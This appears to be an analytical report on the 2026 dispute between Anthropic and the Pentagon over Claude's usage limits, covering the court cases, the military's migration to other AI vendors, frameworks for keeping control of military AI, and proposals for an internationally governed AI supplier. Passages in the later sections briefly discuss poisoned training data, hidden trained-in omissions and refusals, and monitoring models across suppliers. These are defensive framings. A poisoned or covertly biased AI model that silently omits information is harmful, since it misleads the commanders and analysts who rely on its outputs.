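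On this view, a supplier's limit is wrong even if it is sensible and never blocks anything the military wants to do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, complained in his memorandum of 2 March that the company wanted terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Unlike a term that repeats the law, such a term takes some control from lawmakers and gives it to a company that nobody elected.

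Michael also worried that a supplier's limits could keep a commander from using its AI when it was needed most. His first example was that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, the claim the government later dropped in court. His second came from a meeting on 4 December 2025, which he described in a declaration to the court. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer with minutes to respond to an attack could not count on getting an answer.

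The example is weaker on a classified network, where Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. An officer who could not reach the company and went ahead anyway would be breaking a contract, but the software would still run. A refusal trained into the model would be more dangerous because the company could not remove it over the phone, though the Pentagon can test for such refusals. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy itself. Even so, the policy could force an officer to consider a breach of contract in an emergency, a problem that unrestricted software would avoid.

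Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, made the same point about uncertainty in general. Joel Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He thought the court had given too little weight to what happens when a vendor the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objected to a company keeping that control after taking the business.

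Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and concluded that no supplier may hold such a veto. His reasoning applies to any company that restricts military use of its product, whichever uses it forbids.

The accountability argument is strong against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations, but weaker against a limit that both sides know in advance. This is because the officials who decide what to buy are themselves accountable to voters, and they can accept the limit, bargain over it or buy something else. The Pentagon used Claude under these two limits from 2024 and signed its 2025 prototype agreement with Anthropic while they were in force. The limits do not seem to have taken a decision away from elected leaders, since those leaders' own appointees had accepted them.

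A defender of the argument could answer that the choice would disappear if every maker of frontier models adopted the same limit, which would then work almost like a law written by a handful of executives. That fear is reasonable in a market with so few comparable suppliers, but it does not describe February 2026, when Hegseth was telling Anthropic how many other vendors he had.

It is also unclear how much voters have decided when a use is merely lawful. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote today's laws. If Congress never considered software that can read and combine millions of records, the lack of a ban is weak evidence that voters approved its use. I think Congress, rather than a company, should settle the question by changing the law, but that does not oblige the company to sell in the meantime,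 as Thayer accepts.

### The January memorandum and the February deadline

Hegseth turned the conclusion into policy on 9 January 2026 with a memorandum on AI strategy. Under a heading that ends "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The Pentagon had already demanded this of Anthropic in the fall of 2025. The clause still limits the Pentagon to lawful uses, but the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to decide which uses are lawful.

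By then Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions. From 4 December to 4 March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued with Michael by email over the remaining two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. They also exchanged draft contract language. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei based his case on what Claude could do reliably. Anthropic's training and testing had convinced him that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. If used for surveillance, Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". He wrote in a 15 January email that the proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's conduct of operations.

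If this were Anthropic's only reason, its limits would resemble the maximum load a manufacturer sets for an aircraft, which nobody regards as a claim to authority over the air force. Such limits should also loosen as models improve, and the Pentagon could check them with its own tests.

But Anthropic also had moral and political reasons. It told the court that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". In a January essay, Amodei called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A more reliable model would make mass surveillance easier, so no improvement in Claude could remove that concern. The reply about reliability therefore works well for autonomous weapons but only partly for surveillance, where the Pentagon had some basis for seeing Anthropic's limit as a political judgment.

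The dispute became public that winter. Besides the essay, Amodei gave an interview to the *New York Times* on 12 February, and news reports described both sides' positions, citing unnamed sources. The reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". The emails stayed polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

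On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. If it did not, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

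The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the label implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Defense Production Act implies that it is too valuable to give up. In the meeting, Hegseth did not suggest that Anthropic's models were unsafe or open to tampering.

On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" do so. He wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The two sides still disagreed on whether a supplier's limits interfere with the Pentagon's command of the military.

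At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar agencies. Hegseth then ordered the supply chain designation and forbade any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, although the designation treated it as a suspected saboteur. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, blocked Claude immediately. Within a week, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models, and the agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile had sent the company stop-work orders.

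Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. He wrote, "I think we are very close here," and added that he was "running out of time", but they never reached a deal.

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to fight two cases. One statute, Section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global computer industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as intelligence and command networks, but only to reduce the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". The secretary must first find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which alternatives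 the Pentagon considered.

The other statute, Section 4713 of Title 41 (*Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*), comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of a supply chain risk covers manipulation by "any person", so it does not require an adversary. Before an agency acts, its chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must jointly find a significant risk. The agency must also give notice first, unless there is an urgent national security interest.

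The statutes also send challenges to different courts. According to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, a company excluded under the 2018 act can go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in an ordinary trial court in California on 9 March, the same day it filed its D.C. Circuit case. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) stated that it did not receive the Pentagon's written determination under the 2018 act until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

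Hegseth's post of 27 February exceeded his legal authority. Just Security, a law and policy site, described the designation as a tailored tool for protecting the most sensitive military systems, and warned against using it to settle an ideological dispute over contract terms. The Justice Department narrowed its position considerably in court. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under a general license, contractors could even use it to write software for a national security system. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning all commercial activity with Anthropic.

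### What the two courts decided

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation. But on 8 April a panel of the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. The panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported.

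Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Her reasoning about motive matters most for the argument about suppliers. She held that Anthropic's public statements about the limits were protected speech and a substantial reason for the government's actions. She cited the language of the posts, their timing a day after Amodei's statement, and Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a factor that had raised the risk.

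The government answered that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised its work. Nobody in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was public. She concluded that one part of the government had been negotiating, apparently in hope of a deal, while another prepared to punish the company. She wrote that it was plausible the government would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic after punishing it publicly.

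Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. Congress had aimed the statute at covert acts, such as hidden malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She found no articulable reason to expect sabotage. The government had relied partly on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive, who questioned the use of Claude in an operation when talking to a software vendor. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Lin also faulted the Pentagon for giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand and for not explaining why milder measures would be inadequate. She stressed, however, that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

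The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's central holding that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's information systems "presented a statutorily covered national-security risk". The majority also held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that he had not exceeded any limit in the act or the Constitution.

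The judges had signaled their views at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They suggested that this unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, might be enough to justify the supply-risk label. Henderson strongly criticized Hegseth's decision.

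Before that hearing, the panel had asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivering them. Jones Walker, a law firm, expected the technical case for the designation to fail if the appeals judges agreed with Lin that Anthropic cannot affect a deployed model. But a supplier also shapes a model by training it before delivery, and sealing the network does not prevent that. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the majority accepted Anthropic's influence over its models as a security risk.

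The two courts also disagreed about what prompted the designation. In its April order (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026), the D.C. panel attributed it to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, while Lin thought the cause was the public criticism.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
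|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, which concerns sabotage by an adversary | Section 4713, from the 2018 act |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the Pentagon, 2-1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused to relax its contract limits |
| Security risk | No articulable reason to expect sabotage | "Ample support" for a risk from keeping Claude in Pentagon systems |
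| Constitution | Government violated rights to free speech and to notice | Hegseth exceeded no constitutional limit |

Either designation alone is enough to keep Claude out of sensitive Pentagon systems, so Anthropic needs to win both cases. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the one it had lost. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required.

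The trade group CCIA, which represents computer and communications companies and joined a brief for Anthropic, shares the concern. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the decision troubling because it widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

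### From an American company to an international one

The failed negotiation is better evidence than the lawsuits of whether a military would accept an international supplier that limits how its products are used. The judges disagreed about whether the government could blacklist Anthropic, but nobody in either case thought the Pentagon had to buy Claude, so neither ruling directly settles the question.

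Anthropic's case is fairly strong evidence that the Pentagon would refuse a supplier that can restrict it. Anthropic was an American company with a security clearance and a product that Hegseth admired. It had cut its restrictions to two, and the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the Pentagon gave up a model it valued over limits it did not expect to reach, and it was objecting to the principle of a supplier restricting it. An internationally governed supplier would probably have more than two restrictions, since each member state would want to rule out some uses.

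A board of government delegates would also make the accountability argument harder to answer. The delegates might be answerable to voters, but most of those voters would be in other countries. Officials from nine foreign governments could outvote the United States on what an American commander could use the model for.

But the United States could agree to such a board through a treaty. Elected American leaders have accepted treaty limits on their own forces before, including a complete ban on chemical weapons, and few people think this made the military less accountable. The comparison is strongest for limits written into the treaty itself, because the Senate can read them before it consents. It is much weaker if the board can add new limits later by majority vote. A supplier that hopes to serve militaries would therefore do better with a short, fixed list of forbidden uses than with a committee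 that decides as it goes along.

The Pentagon might distrust even a supplier with no usage policy. The government's fear that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude before delivery did not depend on what the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic from punishment. The Pentagon could have the same suspicion of any organization that trains a model, and it would be more suspicious of a project with foreign engineers and funders than of a company in San Francisco. But the Pentagon expanded its work with OpenAI and Google, whose models it also cannot fully inspect. The government seems to apply this argument only to suppliers it already distrusts.

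An international supplier would also have less protection in American courts. Lin presumed that Congress left the usual safeguards out of Section 3252 because most of the adversaries it had in mind were foreign and had no right to due process. Some foreign companies do have that right. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company, had a protected interest and was owed notice. But Anthropic could also claim that the government had punished its speech, which would be much harder for a foreign public body.

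There is also good evidence against this view. The Pentagon worked with Anthropic for about two years under the same limits and did not regard them as a security risk until the dispute. The rule against such limits comes from a memorandum that the next secretary could withdraw. If Lin is right, at least some of the hostility was about publicity, and a supplier that negotiated quietly might have fared better, but quiet negotiation would not have helped if the D.C. Circuit's account is more accurate. I lean toward Lin's version because of Michael's email of 4 March. He is unlikely to have been "very close" to a contract with a company whose terms alone made it a threat.

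The government also kept working with Anthropic. In April the company announced a new model, Mythos, and offered it for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials on 17 April, days after the D.C. Circuit had left the designation under the 2018 act in force. News reports around that time indicated that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model. The terms of the NSA's access are not public, so this does not prove that a Pentagon agency accepted Anthropic's limits again. But officials evidently wanted the model enough to use it despite their distrust of the company.

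Former military leaders were not united behind Hegseth either. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic, including one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers and another from former defense secretary Leon Panetta. The only outside brief for the government came from Thayer. People can oppose blacklisting a company without wanting the military to accept its terms, so the briefs are stronger evidence of opposition to Hegseth's methods than to his principle.

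The Pentagon's agreements also suggest that its principle is narrower than Hegseth's words. Its deals with OpenAI and Google cover the same two subjects, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but in terms that either follow existing law or give the supplier no veto. The Pentagon evidently accepts written limits, but it objected to one that went beyond American law and that only the supplier could waive. An international supplier could try to write rules that avoid this objection, for example by forbidding only what the laws of war already forbid. It would then have little to offer member states that joined in order to restrain military AI.

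How far this example applies to other cases depends most on whether the military has other suppliers. Hegseth could turn Anthropic away because other vendors had models good enough to take over most of the military's work within months. His threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that without those vendors he might have tried to compel Anthropic, but an American secretary cannot compel an organization based abroad and run by ten governments. If such an organization had the best model and would not change its terms, the Pentagon would very likely pay American companies to catch up. Few other militaries have domestic companies that could do that.

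## The case that a military can rely on an outside supplier and keep control

When the Pentagon dropped Claude, it moved the work to other American companies instead of starting to build its own model. It cannot fully inspect those companies' models either. That decision fits the view that a military can keep control without making its own models, as long as it decides how to use them, checks what they produce and can replace any of them. If this view is right, a military could buy from an outside supplier, perhaps even an internationally governed one, without needing a national substitute.

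### Decision sovereignty

Wei and Shu (2026) developed this view in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, in response to the dispute over Claude. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's authority over six parts of a decision that draws on AI. The state sets the policy on which outputs may inform which actions, decides which model or human reviewer handles each task (routing), and chooses which version of a model is in service. It also sets the constraints, including the rules on refusals, and controls the audit records. Its own officials have to approve any action.

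Wei and Shu care most about hosting and updates among the six layers of control described earlier. The six don't include owning the weights or training the model, and Wei and Shu are content to leave training to a supplier. They don't expect a military to do without commercial models, and think that trying to may be unrealistic. They want to keep dependence on a supplier from turning into what they call "decision capture".

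They also argue that having a person approve each decision is not enough to keep control. An officer who signs off on every strike may still have little control if a supplier's rules have already determined which options the officer sees. But an officer could use foreign models constantly and keep control, as long as state-owned software determines what happens to the models' answers.

The alternative, which Wei and Shu call model-centric integration, is to connect military software directly to one supplier's model and rely on that supplier's filters, records and update schedule. This is probably quicker to set up, but it makes the military's procedures depend on the quirks of one product, which becomes a problem when the supplier changes its terms.

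### An intelligence summary when a supplier withdraws

Suppose a naval headquarters wants a daily morning summary of overnight reports on ships near a disputed port. It normally uses a model from company A and keeps one from company B in reserve. Then company A withdraws after a quarrel over terms, and the headquarters loses the right to use its model.

The overnight reports arrive through an interface that the navy controls. Software labels each one with its origin and reliability, so that no one later gives an anonymous tip as much weight as a satellite image. The navy's routing software, part of what Wei and Shu call the "sovereign orchestration layer", then sends the reports to model B because model A is unavailable.

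B returns a form with fixed fields, including each claim, the reports behind it and a confidence level. A used the same form, so the navy's other software does not need to change. The routing software checks whether the navy has approved B for this kind of work and whether any claim falls below the required confidence. If B's confidence about which of two ships left the port is too low, the software sends that claim to a senior analyst.

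The navy's own rules apply next. One might require two independent sources before a summary can state that a ship is carrying missiles. This rule is in the navy's software, not in A's filters or in instructions written for A's model, so it still applies after A leaves. An analyst then compares the summary with the reports and can correct or reject it. The model's output cannot trigger anything by itself, so only an authorized commander can act on the summary, for example by sending a patrol aircraft.

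The software continuously records which model and version it used, the prompts, the rules that applied and any changes people made. If the summaries get worse after the switch, the navy can use these records to find when the problem started and return to an earlier version of B.

The navy also needs a plan for when B is unavailable too. It could use an older model or have analysts read the reports themselves. Wei and Shu consider a system that shuts down safer than one that carries on unchecked, but still brittle if the military has nothing to replace it with. They suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if a supplier "changes policy, withdraws service, or fails certification".

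In practice the switch would be harder. The navy would have to pay for B, test it on secret material and keep its instructions up to date while A handled most of the work. Using the same form also wouldn't make their answers equivalent, since B might report high confidence where A would have reported less. Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual and ran no experiments. They also withhold the inner workings of their own design, the Energetic Paradigm, as proprietary. Their paper therefore describes what such a system should do but provides no evidence that one works.

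### A stricter standard for cyber defense

An earlier proposal, *Digital Sovereignty Control Framework for Military AI-based Cyber Security* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025), calls for human override, audit trails and plans for failure in addition to state control of routing and approval. Maathuis and Cools work at the Open University of the Netherlands and Belgium's Royal Military Academy, in two countries that would find it hard to build a frontier model alone.

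Their framework extends control to the data and the model. Under it, the military should store sensitive data under its own jurisdiction and keep a ledger of where each model came from. It should also run its systems on national military clouds and prioritize components that are "nationally developed or rigorously vetted".

The extra demands exist because some attacks happen before a model reaches the customer. In an attack known as poisoning, an enemy might tamper with the training data so that a model learns to overlook a certain kind of intrusion. If the navy in the example had two models and an enemy had poisoned both, routing software would not help much, but a ledger would at least give investigators somewhere to start.

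Maathuis and Cools also propose ways to measure control, which Wei and Shu leave to future research. A military could track the share of its critical models with a verified origin, how often people override the AI, and how often its fallback systems work. The framework sets no thresholds for these measures, so two militaries could use it and disagree about whether the same supplier was acceptable.

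The stricter standard still allows foreign suppliers. Maathuis and Cools apply it to Ukraine, which has relied on Microsoft and Google during the war for threat intelligence and help protecting its cloud systems. They accept that a country like Ukraine may keep its secure computing on allied or commercial infrastructure under specific agreements, as long as its systems can work at least partially if the allied connections fail. For a supplier, the main difference is that it would have to disclose more. A company that treats its training data as a trade secret could easily fit Wei and Shu's design but might be unable to supply the records that Maathuis and Cools want.

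### The Pentagon replaces Claude

The Pentagon's move away from Claude is the closest thing to a real test of whether a military can replace an AI supplier. The Pentagon started from a poor position, since Claude was already part of many military and national security platforms when President Trump ordered the six-month phase-out (Fortune, 2026). One of them was the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to help commanders find and prioritize targets. McNamee, citing sources who spoke to The Washington Post, wrote that the military was using Claude inside Maven for its campaign in Iran and would continue until a replacement was ready.

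Emil Michael later called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, describing the Pentagon as "solely reliant" on it. But the government had a second frontier model available, at least in principle, because Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on its top-secret cloud in 2024. If Michael's description is accurate, the Pentagon had not set up its work so that it could use both. A second model is of little help if the software works only with the first and the staff know how to use only that one.

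Parts of the military moved away from Anthropic quickly. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove the company's products. About two weeks later, on 20 March, Colonel Arlon Smith said that the Marine Corps would not be using Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Replacing Claude across the Pentagon's classified systems took longer, and in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for that purpose, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

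Michael reported on 10 September, just after the original 180 days had run out, that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. The Pentagon was slightly behind its first schedule, although the deadline no longer applied after the court suspended the order.

He forecast that the Pentagon would finish by the end of that month, but that doesn't show whether it did, and it's unclear whether the 90 percent refers to systems, users or tasks. The last tenth may well have been the hardest to move. The Pentagon lost one possible reason to stop on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of Anthropic, as Federal Times reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

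No reliable public total exists for what the move cost. Circlo, a secondary source whose details deserve some caution, reports that staff went back to analyzing some large datasets by hand in Excel, and that developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It also says that Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, and that some contractors were in no hurry to switch and kept using Claude to develop their workflows while they still could. Circlo puts the value of Palantir's Maven-related contracts at more than $1 billion, but that figure doesn't measure the cost of replacing a model.

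It is also hard to tell whether the replacements are as good. The praise from Maven's users comes secondhand from Michael, who was in charge of the change. In the same week, other officials gave Vincent more mixed accounts of military AI, but they were talking about GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal. One had told staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another, who was far more productive with Claude at home, warned the department to "not oversell where we are in the AI journey". GenAI.mil never offered Claude, so their comments are weak evidence of how the classified work fared without it.

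Even with these gaps, the migration is good evidence that a military can change suppliers. The largest military customer for AI replaced most of its use of a frontier model in just over six months, during a military campaign and without having prepared. A military that had followed Wei and Shu's design could probably have done it faster.

Conditions were easier than in the naval example because the Pentagon left its supplier, rather than being dropped overnight as company A's customer was. Anthropic could not disable the copies on classified networks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing a "smooth transition" with the Pentagon in early March. The old model therefore kept working while the military tested new ones. A military that rented its AI over the internet might not have had that time.

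The Pentagon also still depends on Palantir. Wei and Shu want the state to own the software that routes requests and checks the answers, but in Maven, Palantir built the software around the model and had to repair it when the model changed. If the Pentagon fell out with Palantir, it might find the company considerably harder to replace than a model. Being able to swap models can therefore shift a military's dependence to the company that connects them.

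### Limits that switching does not remove

Changing suppliers achieves little if they all impose the same limits. It seemed they might on the day of the Pentagon's deadline, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's "red lines" on military use, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). But that same night OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks and accepted use for all lawful purposes, terms quite different from Anthropic's.

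Suppliers competing for a large customer would find it hard to keep imposing the same limit on how it uses their models. It could still happen, because the Pentagon has only three comparable suppliers of frontier models, and only those three would have to decide to impose it. A military facing such a limit could retrain an open-weight model instead, though the result would probably be worse. If the limit came from a law, the military could not avoid it by switching suppliers, but it also could not complain that unelected executives had imposed it.

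A harder objection is that a model keeps its trained behavior in any architecture. Wei and Shu acknowledge that suppliers can build restrictions and refusals into a model, yet they list control over refusals among the powers a state should hold. The state's software can provide only part of that control, because it can block an answer but cannot override a refusal.

The software can detect an open refusal and send the request to another model. Omissions are more dangerous. If B had learned to play down a certain type of ship, the morning summary would look complete, and the navy's rules would not block it. The best defense is to give the same reports to models from different suppliers and have people examine the disagreements. This costs more and fails when the models omit the same things, which is quite likely if they learned from much the same material. Testing before deployment also helps,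 but no military can test every situation it will meet.

Wei and Shu also describe a slower effect, in which staff adapt to the model they have. Analysts who get a refusal every time they ask about a subject may stop asking, and after a few years the whole office may avoid the subjects the model refuses to discuss. A second model with different limits would make this easier to notice, but only if staff use it regularly instead of keeping it as a backup.

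A copy of a model that a supplier leaves with a military could soon be surpassed, since Michael observed that the leading model changes "every month", or perhaps every week. But the copy does not get worse at the work it already does. A model that could summarize shipping reports in March can summarize similar reports in September, and the navy may even prefer a version that never changes unexpectedly. Wei and Shu themselves want militaries to be able to hold a model at a fixed version.

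The aging of a frozen copy matters a great deal in cyber defense, where an attacker with a newer model may find weaknesses that the old one misses, and much less in routine paperwork. Its importance also depends on how long the copy has to last. The Pentagon needed Claude to remain useful for about half a year while it moved to other models. A military with no alternative would need its copy to last until it could build a substitute. Most countries would need far longer than half a year to do that, and might never succeed.

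The Pentagon was able to switch suppliers because other companies had models ready to test, and this is the most serious difficulty in applying its experience to a joint supplier. Those companies were also American. A European army that replaced one American model with another would be protected against a dispute with the first company, but not against a US government order that applied to both. Having several suppliers makes a state independent only if the same event is unlikely to cut them all off.

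A joint supplier would leave a military with no alternatives if it were the only supplier, but arguably it does not have to be. Wei and Shu argue that allies could use different models as long as they agree on how to label data, record decisions and obtain human approval. A military could then use the joint supplier's model alongside commercial or open-weight ones and drop it if the terms became unacceptable.

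This works best when the alternatives are nearly as good, but a joint civilian project is meant to reduce the number of separate efforts to build frontier AI. If it succeeded, its members' armed forces would have fewer comparable models to choose from. They could keep older or weaker models in reserve, which might be enough for shipping reports. For tasks where the best model gives a real advantage over an enemy, they would have to trust the joint supplier or pay to keep a rival in business.

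## The case for an internationally governed AI supplier, and what it offers militaries

Whether a military could trust a joint supplier depends on the supplier's rules, which so far exist only in proposals. Since 2023, researchers and think tanks have published several plans for developing frontier AI jointly, ranging from short essays to a draft treaty. A defense ministry considering one of them would need to know who the members are, who holds the model weights, whether its forces may use the models, and what happens to AI work outside the project. The most detailed plans cover these points fairly well, except for military use.

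### The plans and their members

Many of the plans take their name from CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva whose member states share particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" in 2017. People still disagree about whether such an institution should train frontier models, build socially useful applications or study AI safety.

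In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes a version "for civilian rather than military purposes". A small but growing coalition of countries and companies would start with highly secure data centers and a shared safety plan, and only then combine their resources to train much more capable models. He relies mainly on the coalition's large lead to contain outside projects, since smaller rivals could not catch up even by ignoring safety.

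*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European version. The first members would be the EU states and their partners in the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Private companies could keep developing AI, and the new body would pass much of its research to European industry.

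*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a much stricter plan. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to train models above a computing limit, suggested as 10^24 (a trillion trillion) operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 20 times as many, so no company could legally train another model on that scale. Cloud companies would have to block large training runs by anyone other than MAGIC. Any state could join, and the United States and China might lead it. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips.

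Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its model on the organization that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research group describes as work in progress, follows with a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries important to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The draft leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make China more likely to join later as an ordinary member. Members would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10^27 operations, and countries that broke this limit would lose all AI-related trade.

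*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) examines a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western companies. Belfield considers a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable" because frontier AI has so many military uses and the espionage risk would be too high. He thinks the F-35 fighter program is a better comparison than CERN. The United States leads that program, and allies pay to join one of three tiers, which determine how much technology they get and how soon they receive aircraft. Belfield would not ban private frontier projects, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it, until the other projects joined.

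Several newer plans are for countries other than the United States and China. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) called for an "Airbus for AI", an international lab that would train open-source base models and give them away. The name refers to the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is meant to get "bridge powers" to act before they become more dependent on the two leading countries. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote it, according to Oxford DPIR's *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project*. Taylor and Tan, in *AI Multilateralism*, suggest that a small coalition start with shared infrastructure and civilian pilots, such as monitoring for biological threats.

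One such effort has begun on a small scale. About 30 researchers and officials from institutions in Switzerland, India, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and elsewhere met in Paris in May 2026 to plan Project Tapestry, according to AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition*. They want to find out whether a network of institutions can train a frontier-scale model together.

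### Who would hold the weights

The Airbus plan gives a military the most freedom, because any army, including an enemy's, could download the weights and keep them. Petropoulos and colleagues also propose publishing early models, but they would license the weights only to qualified firms as the models became more dangerous, and in extreme cases would keep the weights and offer only an online service. A military would probably want the most capable models, whose weights are the least likely to be shared under this plan.

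Hausenloy and colleagues would keep everything at one site or, failing that, in a network of fewer than ten labs. They would cut the systems off from the internet and vet the scientists strictly. *Taking control* (2023), a later statement of the plan, also calls for regular vulnerability testing. Brundage would also guard the strongest models centrally, but he would let people use them remotely, and he would send weaker versions to secure data centers around the world.

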